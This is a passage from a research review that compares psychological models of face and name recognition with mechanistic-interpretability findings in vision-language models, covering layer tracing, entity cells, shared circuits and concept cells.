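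Ko and colleagues found the same general pattern in two newer models. To choose layers for their method of removing information about a person, they ranked the MLPs by their effect on picture questions, excluded layers 0 and 1, and kept the top-ranked MLPs, equal in number to a quarter of the model's layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, these were in layers 7 to 13. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36, they were more scattered: layers 8, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18 and 20 to 22. Because the number of layers selected is fixed in advance, the lists show where the strongest effects are but not how wide the range is.

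The choice of layers hardly depended on which people were used. When Ko and colleagues repeated the trace with other groups of 25 invented people, pairs of groups shared an average of 6.6 of the seven selected layers. These layers are therefore part of a general route from pictures to facts. If the model has anything like a face recognition unit for Williams, it would have to be a much smaller part of these layers.

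The result for layers 7 to 12 is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' crossover at layer 20 in the same model because the two experiments intervene on different things. Ko and colleagues restored $m_i^{(l)}$, the MLP's contribution at one layer. Cohen and colleagues replaced $h_i^{(l)}$, the whole state, which includes everything that earlier layers have added. A contribution made at layer 10 remains in the state until attention moves it elsewhere. Replacing the state at layer 16 can therefore still change the answer, even if the MLPs made most of their contribution several layers earlier.

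Together, the results suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B processes the photograph of Williams in two steps. First, MLPs at the image positions, mostly in layers 7 to 12, add information that distinguishes him from other people. Attention then carries this information to the question, mainly between layers 15 and 20. The freezing experiment fits this sequence, because LLaVA-1.5-7B caught up with the other models when it could process the image up to layer 13. The comparison is inexact, since Cohen and colleagues asked for the names of real celebrities, while Ko and colleagues asked for facts about invented people.

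The reason photographs take effect later than names is less clear. Ko and colleagues think a name can act immediately through its surface form, whereas the model must first combine information from many image tokens to use a photograph. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens enter the decoder already resembling representations of text from its middle layers. Another possibility, then, is that the earliest MLPs may have little to respond to, so the image tokens pass through almost unchanged until they reach layers that can process them. Only the first explanation involves anything like assembling a description of a face.

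Other methods put the identity at different depths. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which translates an internal state into the word the model would most strongly predict if that state were the final one. At one image token from a picture of the Korean singer Jungkook, the predicted words in Gemma3-12B were unrelated to him up to about layer 30. Around layer 34 the word became "Jungkook", and later "BTS", the name of his group. The logit lens inherently gives a late estimate, because the translation is only reliable for states that resemble those of the last layer.

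*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) provides evidence of similarity at much earlier layers. Its method takes the internal representation of a concept from text, such as "Jupiter", and generates an image that produces a matching representation at the same layer. If a second model recognises Jupiter in the image, the text and image representations must correspond at that layer. Tests on over 100 concepts, including ten famous people, found alignment as early as the first layer. A failed test doesn't rule out alignment, because the search for an image may have gone wrong. Even a successful test shows only that a specially generated image matches the text, not that an ordinary photograph of Williams would.

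### The face and the rest of the picture

The psychological models start from a face, but the experiments by Cohen and colleagues and Ko and colleagues swap whole photographs, so the clothes, background and any visible writing change too. The results show where in the vision-language model the picture has its effect, but not which part of the picture matters. Cohen and colleagues note, for example, that a model could mistake a football fan in a team shirt for a player.

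In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how such details contribute to recognition in four recent models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. On 1,257 questions about entities in pictures, an average of 76.3% of the errors came from misidentifying the entity. The models answered 84.9% of these failed questions correctly when given the entity's name instead of the picture. Recognition is a larger obstacle here than in Cohen and colleagues' study, partly because that study excluded every entity the model could not name.

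Min and colleagues inserted text into reasoning that had ended in a wrong identification, to see what would help. They chose entities that the model had recognised in some attempts but not in others, so it must have had the necessary knowledge. The inserted text was either a distinctive visual detail, which they call an entity-recall clue, or a further general description of the image. In a painting of a bearded man, for example, keys beside him are a clue that suggests Saint Peter. Inserted just before the model's first wrong guess, a clue raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points over inserting nothing, and a description raised it by 2.1. Inserted after that guess, a clue still raised accuracy by 7.2 points, while a description lowered it by 0.7.

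Min and colleagues accepted a clue only if another language model could name the entity from the clue alone, without the picture. The inserted text was therefore enough to identify the entity, so it unsurprisingly worked better than a general description. The experiment shows that models can reach an identity through a verbal description of a detail, which is neither a face nor a name. The network version of the stage theory allows for this because its links also run from facts to identity nodes. For example, someone might work out who Williams is from a costume in one of his films without recognising his face.

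However, models do not need such clues to identify an entity. Min and colleagues found a usable clue in only 30.4% of cases in WorldVQA, another set of images. Qwen3.5-9B identified 30.3% of the entities in images with a clue and 16.3% of those in images without one. Both sets of results combine people with places, artworks and other entities, so they cannot show how often models identify people by something other than the face.

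Shahgir and colleagues came closer to isolating the face. They had an image generator produce four close-up pictures of each of 14 celebrities, with different clothes, hairstyles, lighting and poses. Most of the Qwen3-VL and Gemma3 models they tested could name ten or eleven of the celebrities in at least one of the four pictures. Without the celebrities' usual clothes and hair, the models probably had to rely mainly on the face. The evidence is limited to East Asian men. Shahgir and colleagues used a single group so that models could not succeed by noticing someone's sex or ethnicity, and chose this one because the models recognised its members more consistently than those of other groups.

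The models then had to match a reference face to one of four faces in a second picture, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 83.9% of known celebrities correctly and 65.7% of artificial faces, which it could not have known. The figures were 77.1% and 41.1% for Qwen3-VL-2B, and 50.4% and 36.5% for Gemma3-12B. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that a model that can name a face compares names and does not need to compare the faces themselves.

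The celebrities may have been easier to tell apart than the artificial faces. When Shahgir and colleagues skipped the written answer and compared the image tokens directly, the known faces also had an advantage, 92.8% to 74.1% in Qwen3-VL-8B. A separate experiment with abstract shapes supports their interpretation, because the shapes stayed the same and only the names were new. Teaching Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the shapes raised its matching accuracy from 29.0% to between 62.8% and 86.0%, depending on the kind of name. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with faces.

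### Matching the faces of strangers

The 1986 model has a separate path for comparing unfamiliar faces, so a VLM could be good at recognising celebrities and poor at comparing strangers. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether 27 open models could tell if two cropped faces belonged to the same person, as they did in half of the pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B had the best average over six datasets, 81.1%, compared with 97.3% for a specialised face recognition network. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 93.3% on a standard dataset of web photographs but 66.0% on pairs with an age gap of 30 years.

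LLaVA-1.5-7B scored exactly 50% on each of the six datasets, the score it would get by always giving the same answer. The same model named 294 celebrities in POPVQA. One explanation is that it recognises celebrities largely by what surrounds the face, since the matching test used cropped pictures. Another is that it cannot compare two pictures and report the result, whatever information it has about the faces. The second explanation is plausible because Shahgir and colleagues compared image tokens directly and found that other models have more information about faces than can be inferred from their answers.

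The accuracy of these models also varies with the demographic group of the faces they compare. On a dataset that separates four such groups, Qwen2-VL-7B was correct for 76.7% of Caucasian pairs and 60.4% of African pairs, while the specialised network's accuracy ranged from 97.7% to 99.3%. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used the same dataset but measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system accepts mismatched pairs as often as it rejects matching ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate was about 35% on that dataset and 10.4% on a second one that provides several images of each person. Averaging over images seems to help these models considerably. Neither benchmark covers the leading commercial systems.

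The InternVL family may show the opposite pattern to LLaVA-1.5-7B. InternVL3-8B averaged 72.1% in Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's matching test. Shahgir and colleagues showed its successor, InternVL3.5-14B, four pictures each of 21 very famous people. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, Cristiano Ronaldo once, and the other 18 never. If one version could match strangers but not name celebrities, that would support separate paths for unfamiliar and familiar faces. These results come from different versions, so they are only a reason to run both tests on the same model.

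InternVL3.5 called Lionel Messi "Cristiano Ronaldo" in two of four pictures and mostly gave the members of BTS other East Asian names. It had apparently identified the kind of person pictured but not the individual. The enrichment account predicts such errors, but a stage model could also explain them as responses of the wrong face recognition unit.

### Whether people are a special case

If VLMs had a dedicated route for faces, their results for people should differ from those for other entities, but the overall gap between picture and name does not show this consistently. The table gives this gap in percentage points for each entity type in POPVQA.

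| Model | Celebrities | Landmarks | Paintings | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.1 | 22.2 | 17.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP | 10.1 | 23.6 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP | 15.3 | 20.0 | 9.6 | 23.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 17.9 | 12.2 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.5 | 1.5 | −16.8 | 4.9 |

Cohen and colleagues see no general relation between the type of entity and the size of the gap, but the two strongest models have their largest gap for celebrities. Qwen2-VL's gap is 12.5 points for people but only 4.3 overall, because it answered questions about paintings better from the picture than from the title. Cohen and colleagues believe seeing a painting allows better guesses.

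People are also harder for the models to identify. Judging by the dataset's proportions, LLaVA-1.5-7B identified about 3% of the celebrities and 59% of the logos, and Qwen2-VL about 13% and 79%. The writing on many logos explains part of this difference, but not why Qwen2-VL identified more of the landmarks (about 38%) than of the celebrities. Faces may be more alike than buildings, and developers may have limited what their models learn about faces, so the low rates are not evidence of a special mechanism for people. The swapping experiment suggests a common mechanism, since exchanging a person for a logo produced almost the same curve as exchanging two entities of the same type.

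Research on vision networks gives more reason to expect specialisation. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. Networks trained on both tasks developed largely separate systems for them, though nothing in the design favoured faces. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the early stages were shared and only the final stages were specific to faces. In a talk about this research, Dobs reported that food and cars were less separated from objects than faces were.

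Later studies found face-selective units in networks whose training more closely resembles that of VLM encoders. CLIP is trained with contrastive learning, which gives matching images and captions similar representations and mismatched ones different representations. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that contrastive training on unlabeled images is enough to produce units selective for faces and other categories. Disabling the units for different categories caused different deficits. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports that networks trained without labels also contain units that respond selectively to faces across several standard image sets.

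*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) offers a more direct test with a new multimodal model, Topo-Omni, in which units that respond to similar inputs lie close together, much as neurons do in the brain. Suppressing the 10% of units in its vision encoder that were most selective for faces impaired its classification of face pictures. Driving 15% of the face-selective units towards "face" made the model report a face for nearly any picture.

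Such units detect that a picture contains a face. A face recognition unit for Williams would have to respond to his face but not to Tom Hanks's, and none of these studies tested that. In the 1986 model, face-selective units would belong to structural encoding, the step before recognition. They resemble the "face-detection gate" that some neuroscientists propose for the macaque brain, a mechanism that detects whether something is a face before detailed processing begins. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes an unresolved dispute over whether this brain region processes faces with specialised mechanisms or general ones.

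Units in a neural network can be selective for faces without training. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the weights of AlexNet, an early vision network, and found that some units still responded more strongly to faces than to 15 other classes of images. Finding face-selective units in a VLM would therefore not show by itself that the model had learned a special route for people. The disruption in Topo-Omni is better evidence because it shows that the model uses the units.

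### How much the architecture explains

The first prediction holds in its weak form, largely because of how VLMs are built. Images and text enter a VLM separately, and the model has to process a picture before it can retrieve a fact about the person shown, whether or not it has anything like the psychologists' stages.

A network's layered design only partly determines what each layer does. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* compared a vision network with recordings of human brain activity. The architecture alone produced some similarity, but the layers corresponded to successive stages in the brain only after the network had learned to categorise objects. Likewise, the design of VLMs would have allowed the MLPs to act on names and photographs in the same layers, rather than on names in layers 0 to 5 and on photographs in layers 7 to 12. Ko and colleagues'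 result therefore supports separate routes inside the decoder. However, the separate-circuits account predicts this result equally well, and the evidence comes from invented people whom the model learned about in one additional round of training.

The strong form of the prediction has no support so far, because no study covered here identifies a component that responds to one person's face in many photographs but not to the person's written name. Finding one for Williams would require pictures of him at different ages and in different roles, and pictures of other men in the same clothes and settings, so that only his face could identify him.

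## Whether face and name meet in one identity representation

The second prediction is that the photograph of Robin Williams and his written name produce a shared identity representation in a VLM, specific to him rather than to American comic actors in general. The photograph and the name first take effect in different layers of the decoder, but both could still lead to this shared representation before the model retrieves a fact.

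### Neurons that respond to a face and a name

Human brains contain neurons that behave somewhat like identity nodes. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to find the source of their seizures. This region includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed several different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response.

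The recordings covered 993 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons whose signals could not be separated. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject, usually a person. One unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the words "Halle Berry", but not for pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. Another responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and pictures of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. This unit may have responded to the temple because the patient believed it was the opera house, or because the two buildings look alike.

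Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) describes neurons that fired for both a picture of Oprah Winfrey and her written name. According to Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People*, concept cells also respond to "he" or "she" when the pronoun refers to the person the cell represents. A VLM must do something similar to answer the visual question about Williams, because "the subject of this image" refers to him without naming him.

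However, the evidence for a link between face and name is quite limited. Only eight of the 132 responsive units fired selectively for both a subject and its written name. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also doubted that any of these neurons represents just one person, because some units responded to two people. In addition, if each neuron responded to only one of the thousands of people and things a patient knows, a set of 94 pictures would rarely include the right one.

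It is also unclear whether concept cells function as identity nodes. Volfart, Jonas and colleagues (2020) note in *Neurophysiological evidence for crossmodal (face-name) person-identity representation* that researchers associate these cells with forming and recalling memories of events, not with the lasting general knowledge that an identity node gives access to.

### Neurons that respond to a type of face

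A neuron can respond to several people simply because they look alike. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities while recording from their amygdala and hippocampus. Of the 155 neurons that distinguished between the celebrities, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several, on average two or three.

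To see what these celebrities had in common, Cao and colleagues used a neural network trained on faces to arrange the photographs by appearance. The network had no other information about the people. Of the 102 neurons, 42 each responded only to celebrities in a single region of this arrangement, who shared features such as skin tone, eye shape or lip thickness. These neurons responded about equally to celebrities the patients knew and those they didn't.

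The result complicates any search for identity nodes that uses only photographs. A neuron that fires for every picture of Williams may be responding to a type of face, and researchers could detect this only by also testing people who closely resemble him. Appearance and knowledge are also hard to separate. Cao and colleagues classified 62 of the neurons by whether the people they responded to looked alike or were associated in people's minds. Sixteen neurons fit only the first pattern, six only the second, 21 both, and 19 neither.

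Cao and colleagues suggest that neurons for facial features and neurons for individuals work at different stages, with the first helping to produce the second, and they don't regard their finding as a refutation of concept cells. The 1986 model similarly moves from descriptions of the face to the person. Cao and colleagues showed their patients only faces, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the neurons would also have responded to a name.

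### A hub or direct connections

Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether faces and names meet in one place in the brain. Volfart and colleagues describe two views. On one view, the left anterior temporal lobe mainly processes names, the right mainly processes faces, and the two exchange information directly. Damage to the left lobe tends to affect name recognition more, while damage to the right tends to affect face recognition more. On the other view, both lobes form a hub that combines all kinds of information about a person. Its supporters point to semantic dementia, in which both lobes degenerate and patients lose knowledge whether they are tested with words, pictures or sounds.

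Volfart and colleagues ran an experiment to decide between these views. Participants saw faces and written names of one celebrity, such as Donald Trump, at a rate of four per second, except that every seventh item showed or named someone else. If the brain treats Trump's face and name as the same person, its response should weaken with repetition and recover each time the identity changes, which happened 0.571 times per second. Scalp electrodes recorded a response at this rate in all 12 participants.

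Separate populations of neurons for faces and names could also produce such a response. In a second experiment, 20 participants therefore saw streams in which only the faces, or only the names, belonged to the repeated celebrity. If the populations work independently, the response to the mixed stream should equal the sum of the responses to these two streams. Over the left side of the brain, about 30% of the mixed-stream response was in excess of that sum. In seven patients with electrodes inside the left temporal lobe, a few sites also responded to a change of person only in the mixed stream.

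This is good evidence that the brain connects a person's face and name automatically, but weaker evidence for a hub. If seeing Trump's face activates the representation of his name through a direct link, repetition could weaken the response across both formats without any shared representation. The sites inside the temporal lobe are harder to explain this way, but there were few of them. Fransson and colleagues found that their 31 participants learned facts about invented characters no better when they could also see the character's face, hear the character's voice, or both. Each group had only 10 or 11 members, though, and a hub might help people retrieve facts without helping to store them.

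A hub could represent Williams with one neuron or with a pattern across thousands. The network by Burton and colleagues uses one unit per person, but a pattern would also satisfy the prediction if it is specific to Williams and both his face and his name produce it.

### Person neurons in CLIP

The discovery of concept cells prompted a comparison with artificial networks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). The researchers studied several versions of CLIP, the type of network LLaVA uses as its vision encoder. They found single neurons that responded to a particular person or character in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. A "Spider-Man" neuron, for example, responded to the character in costume, to comic-book drawings and to an image of the word "spider".

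Goh and colleagues found that Donald Trump was the only person with a dedicated neuron in every version of CLIP they examined. More than 90% of the images that strongly activated this neuron showed Trump or something related to him. It also responded, less strongly, to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues compare such a neuron to a landscape of associations in which the person is "simply the tallest peak". In the network theory, an identity node also becomes slightly active for associated people, but the activation reaches it through shared facts. The neuron in CLIP may instead combine the person and the associations from the start.

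Most people whom CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them by a combination of neurons, many of which stand for related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron contributes to the representation of Pence. Sometimes even a combination is hard to find. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* mentions that CLIP can often identify a photograph as coming from San Francisco, although the researchers found neither a neuron for the city nor a clear set of component concepts.

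Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's vision encoder, so these neurons responded to images of written names. In a VLM, a name typed into the question never reaches the vision encoder, so these neurons cannot be where the typed name and the photograph meet. Any such meeting point has to be in the decoder.

### Entity cells

The best candidates for identity nodes in a decoder are the entity cells that Yona and colleagues reported in April 2026. To find these neurons in text-only models, they chose 200 popular entities, 48 of them people, though not Williams. They gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They then calculated a stability score for neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$:

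$$S_{\ell j} = \frac{\left(\text{mean}_i\; z_{\ell j}(x_i)\right)^2}{\text{SD}_i\; z_{\ell j}(x_i) + \epsilon}$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the prompts about the entity, and $z$ is the neuron's activation measured in standard deviations from its average over 399 unrelated prompts. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The score is higher for neurons that respond strongly and to a similar degree whatever the question. A neuron with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 scores about 64, while one with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores about 20.

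The neuron with the highest score became the candidate cell for that entity. The search covered all 28 layers, but for 99% of the entities the candidate was in layers 0 to 5. A high score doesn't guarantee that the neuron is selective, because the score doesn't compare the entity with others. Yona and colleagues also list their use of only two prompts per entity as a limitation, since it makes the standard deviation unreliable. The case for entity cells therefore depends on the results of changing the neurons' activity.

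One test suppressed the candidate cell by multiplying its activation by a negative number. With a factor of −3 on Barack Obama's cell, the model's score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Cells for 131 of the 200 entities passed this test, including 26 of the 48 people. Passing meant that suppression damaged recall for the matching entity without disrupting the model in general.

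Yona and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall. But a negative factor reverses a neuron's contribution rather than just removing it, and in Obama's case also triples its strength. This could also cancel information about Obama that other neurons supply. Setting the activation to zero would be a fairer test of necessity.

In the other test, Yona and colleagues activated a cell in a question without the name, to see whether that was sufficient for the model to answer. They used only the 131 cells that had passed the first test. Activating the matching cell succeeded in 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer from the real name. Activating another entity's cell succeeded in only 1.8%, as did using the average state of many entities with no cell activated. Using five neurons per entity instead of one hardly improved the results. The 63.3%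 is probably somewhat too high, because Yona and colleagues chose the strength of activation that worked best for each entity, but it is far above the controls.

The same cell also responded to different forms of a name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to one neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages and scripts. The Paris result is the most impressive because the different scripts share no tokens. Other entries in the published list suggest that some cells respond to words rather than identities. "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" have the same top neuron, and so do "Madrid" and the football club "Atlético de Madrid". The names in each pair end with the same word, and Yona and colleagues took their recordings at that word. Helen's candidate cell failed the suppression test, but the football club's passed.

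The effects were weaker in other model families. The table shows how many of the 200 candidate cells passed each test.

| Model | Passed suppression test | Also passed activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the last four models, only 30 to 50% of the altered names led to exactly the same neuron, and the candidate neurons were generally spread over more layers and deeper in the network. In OLMo-7B, suppressing one entity's neuron also damaged recall for the comparison entity. Models in these families may represent a person with a group of neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss.

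### Whether a photograph could activate an entity cell

Yona and colleagues found all these cells using text alone, so their results cannot show which part of the network theory Obama's cell corresponds to. It could be his identity node, which his face would also activate, or a name recognition unit, which only his name would activate.

The layers involved suggest that the cells are name recognition units. The cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 0 to 5, whereas photographs take effect mainly from about layer 7 in the models that Ko and colleagues traced. A later layer cannot activate a neuron in an earlier one during the same pass. If a VLM identifies Obama's face only after layer 5, the photograph therefore bypasses his cell, and the face and name routes can meet only in a later layer, if they meet at all.

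The weakness of this argument is that its layer figures come from different models. Yona and colleagues studied a text-only model, and Ko and colleagues studied VLMs. The closest match is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose decoder started as a Qwen2.5 language model, but its extensive training on images and text may have moved the cells or changed what they respond to. Instruction training does not seem to do this, since the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, but training on images is a much larger change.

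An early cell could also respond to a face without showing up in Ko and colleagues' results. They measured the effect of whole MLPs, which could easily hide a single neuron's contribution, and they excluded layers 0 and 1 when selecting the most important layers. Cohen and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests that the vision encoder already supplies some identities, which a cell in layer 2 could in principle detect.

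A direct experiment would settle whether Obama's face and name activate the same neuron. A researcher would take a VLM built on the same language model, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and first repeat the text search to check that the Obama neuron, which is neuron 10941 in layer 2 of the text-only model, still exists. They would then show the VLM many photographs of Obama and record the neuron's activation at every image token and every later position. The photographs should contain no written names. The comparison pictures should include other Black American politicians in suits, to check that the neuron isn't just responding to that general description.

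The recording would have to stop before the model writes Obama's name, because the written name is fed back into the model as text and could itself activate the cell. If the cell responds to the photographs, the researcher could suppress it and check whether the model fails questions about the pictured Obama but still answers questions about Trump. If the cell doesn't respond, the researcher could calculate the same stability score over photographs instead of prompts to look for a neuron in a later layer that responds to Obama's face, then test whether that neuron also responds to his name.

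Two studies have used similar methods. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) connected a vision encoder to a language model whose weights stayed fixed. Some neurons in the language model converted visual information into related words and affected the captions it wrote. The language model had learned only from text, so neurons formed in text training can evidently respond to pictures later. But this conversion took place deeper in the network, and the neurons represented visual concepts, not known individuals.

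*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a way to rate single neurons in models such as LLaVA on both images and text. One model writes a description of what a neuron responds to, and two others use the description to predict the neuron's activity, one at image tokens and the other at text tokens. The neuron's visual and text scores are the accuracies of these two predictions. A neuron for Obama's identity should score well on both with the description "Barack Obama" and worse with "American politician".

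### Evidence for separate circuits

The most detailed comparison of the two routes appears at first to support the separate-circuits account. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three VLMs five tasks, each in a written and a visual version. In one task, the model read a name such as "Dennis Rodman" or saw a photograph, then had to say which sport the person plays. Other questions were about musicians' instruments and the countries of famous landmarks. The researchers removed pictures that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

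For each version of a task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons mostly responsible for the model's answer. They estimated how much each component affected the answer, averaged the estimates over many prompts and kept the highest-scoring components. To check a circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with activity from a different prompt. They accepted the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer.

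On average, the written and visual circuits shared only 18% of their components, after a correction for chance. For two circuits of 100 components each, this would mean about 30 in common. The overlap was almost zero at the positions that contain the name or the image, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The natively multimodal Gemma 3 also had largely separate circuits, so the separation is not just a result of adding vision to a finished language model.

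Circuits with different components can still perform the same function. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by exchanging components between the visual and textual circuits. Performance barely fell when they exchanged the components at the question positions or at the last position, but exchanging those that process the name or the image reduced it to the level obtained with random components.

This pattern suggests that names and photographs need different processing at first but that later components can work with the result of either. It doesn't require an identity node. The questions ask for a sport, an instrument or a country, and a model could name the sport from "basketball player" without knowing which player it sees. The exchange also concerned which components stayed active, not the information inside them, so it doesn't show that Rodman's face and name led to the same internal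 state.

The low overlap is equally weak evidence against an identity node. Nikankin and colleagues averaged each component's importance over questions about many people. A neuron that matters only for Rodman would have a large effect on a few prompts and almost none on the rest, so its average could easily be too low for it to be included in a circuit. The method might therefore find separate circuits for names and faces even if each person had a neuron shared by both. The result rules out a large common mechanism for reading names and faces, but the stage models do not claim that one exists.

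Nikankin and colleagues also compared the image tokens with the tokens of the matching text. The two grew more similar through the layers, but the similarity was high only after much of the image information had moved to later positions. When the researchers copied image states from later layers back into earlier ones, accuracy on visual tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap with the text versions of the tasks. Accuracy on factual recall rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. If a face merely needed to resemble a name sooner to reach the same node, copying the states should have helped more with questions about people and landmarks. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that recognising visual entities also requires better processing at the question positions.

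### Evidence for a shared space

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, argue that language models convert different kinds of input into a common form in their middle layers. They take the name from the theory of a hub in the human temporal lobes. Their hypothesis requires that an input is closer to its counterpart in another format than to something unrelated. For a photograph and a name, the condition would be

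$$\text{sim}(\text{photo of Williams},\ \text{"Robin Williams"}) > \text{sim}(\text{photo of Williams},\ \text{unrelated text})$$

where sim is the similarity between the internal states that the two inputs produce. Wu and colleagues tested the condition on 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes and their captions. In both LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones, although neither model's training had directly rewarded this similarity.

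They also showed that Chameleon uses the common form. They gave it an image with two colours and replaced the internal states for one of them with a vector derived from the word for a third colour. At the best layers, the model named the new colour and still named the untouched one correctly in more than 80% of 48 cases. The untouched colour was a control, which showed that the inserted word had not taken over the whole answer.

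The hypothesis is compatible with an identity node but requires much less. Williams's photograph would only have to be represented closer to his name than to "the Eiffel Tower", and the attributes "man" and "actor" would be enough for that. A test of identity would have to check whether the photograph is closer to his name than to the names of other American comic actors of his generation. Wu and colleagues did not test people, and colours are a poor substitute because recognising red involves only its appearance. The study that generated images from the internal representations of text did include famous people, which makes it plausible that faces and names share a common form, but its matching images were artificial.

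### How far the routes converge

Only a weak form of the second prediction has support. A VLM's later components can use information from a name or a photograph, and the representations of the two become more alike as they pass through the decoder. To establish a true identity node, a researcher would have to show that one component or pattern responds to both a person's face and the name in the question, and that it distinguishes this person from similar people. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B distinguish people reasonably well, but only for text. The experiments on shared circuits and shared spaces cover both kinds of input but do not distinguish individuals.

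If the early entity cells respond only to names, the face and name routes could still meet at the question or at the last position, where attention brings together information from earlier in the sequence. But matching activity there might not reflect a shared identity representation. In the standard account of text-only recall, attention carries the requested fact itself from the name to the last position. Williams's photograph and his name might therefore produce the same activity because both have led to "Marsha", even if the model never represents him as one person.

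## Recognising that someone is known without saying who

A VLM could also register only that the person in a photograph is familiar, which is simpler than identifying them. The third prediction is that this can happen without the model retrieving a name or any facts, as it did for the diarists who found someone familiar but could recall nothing more.

### Thresholds and covert recognition

In the 1986 model, Robin Williams looks familiar when his face recognition unit responds strongly enough, whereas in the network version his identity node has to reach a threshold. Burton and colleagues add that this threshold only determines when the network signals familiarity. Units below it can still pass activation on, so a face can affect later steps without seeming familiar.

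Some people with prosopagnosia show this effect. They have lost the ability to recognise faces, often after a brain injury, but still know people by their voices or names. Psychologists call the effect covert recognition, and *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2024) summarises the evidence for it. Familiar faces changed the electrical conductance of some patients' skin, a sign of arousal. Patients also learned to pair faces with names faster when the pairs were correct. When they classified printed names as those of politicians or pop stars, the face shown with each name affected their speed, although they could not say whose face it was.

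Burton, Young and colleagues (1991), in *Understanding covert recognition*, reproduced the results of one such patient, PH, by altering a single set of connections in the network. DeGutis, Chiu and colleagues (2014), in *Face processing improvements in prosopagnosia*, identify these as the connections from face recognition units to identity nodes. When these connections are weak, the nodes receive too little activation for the patient to recognise anyone.

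In the example network with Williams and Tom Hanks, reducing the strength of the link between Williams's face unit and his identity node from 1.0 to 0.3 makes the node settle at about 0.12 instead of 0.46. If the threshold for familiarity is 0.2, the network never registers his face as familiar. But the node is still well above its resting level of −0.1, so it would reach the threshold sooner if his written name came next.

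Other researchers proposed that face recognition in these patients was intact but disconnected from awareness. A patient, PV, provided evidence against this. She could not name any of eight faces shown together until the researchers told her that all eight people had the same profession. She then recognised them as politicians, named seven and gave biographical details about the eighth. The hint could help a weakened recognition system by adding activation, but it is harder to see how it would reconnect an intact system to awareness.

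Pitcher and colleagues found a similar effect using several photographs of the same person. In the first session, their patient, Herschel, failed to recognise six of the ten celebrities from any single photograph. He recognised three of those six when he saw all the photographs of each person together. He never mistook an unfamiliar face for a familiar one. But the improvement was inconsistent, and in a second session five weeks later he failed to recognise one of the three, the politician Priti Patel.

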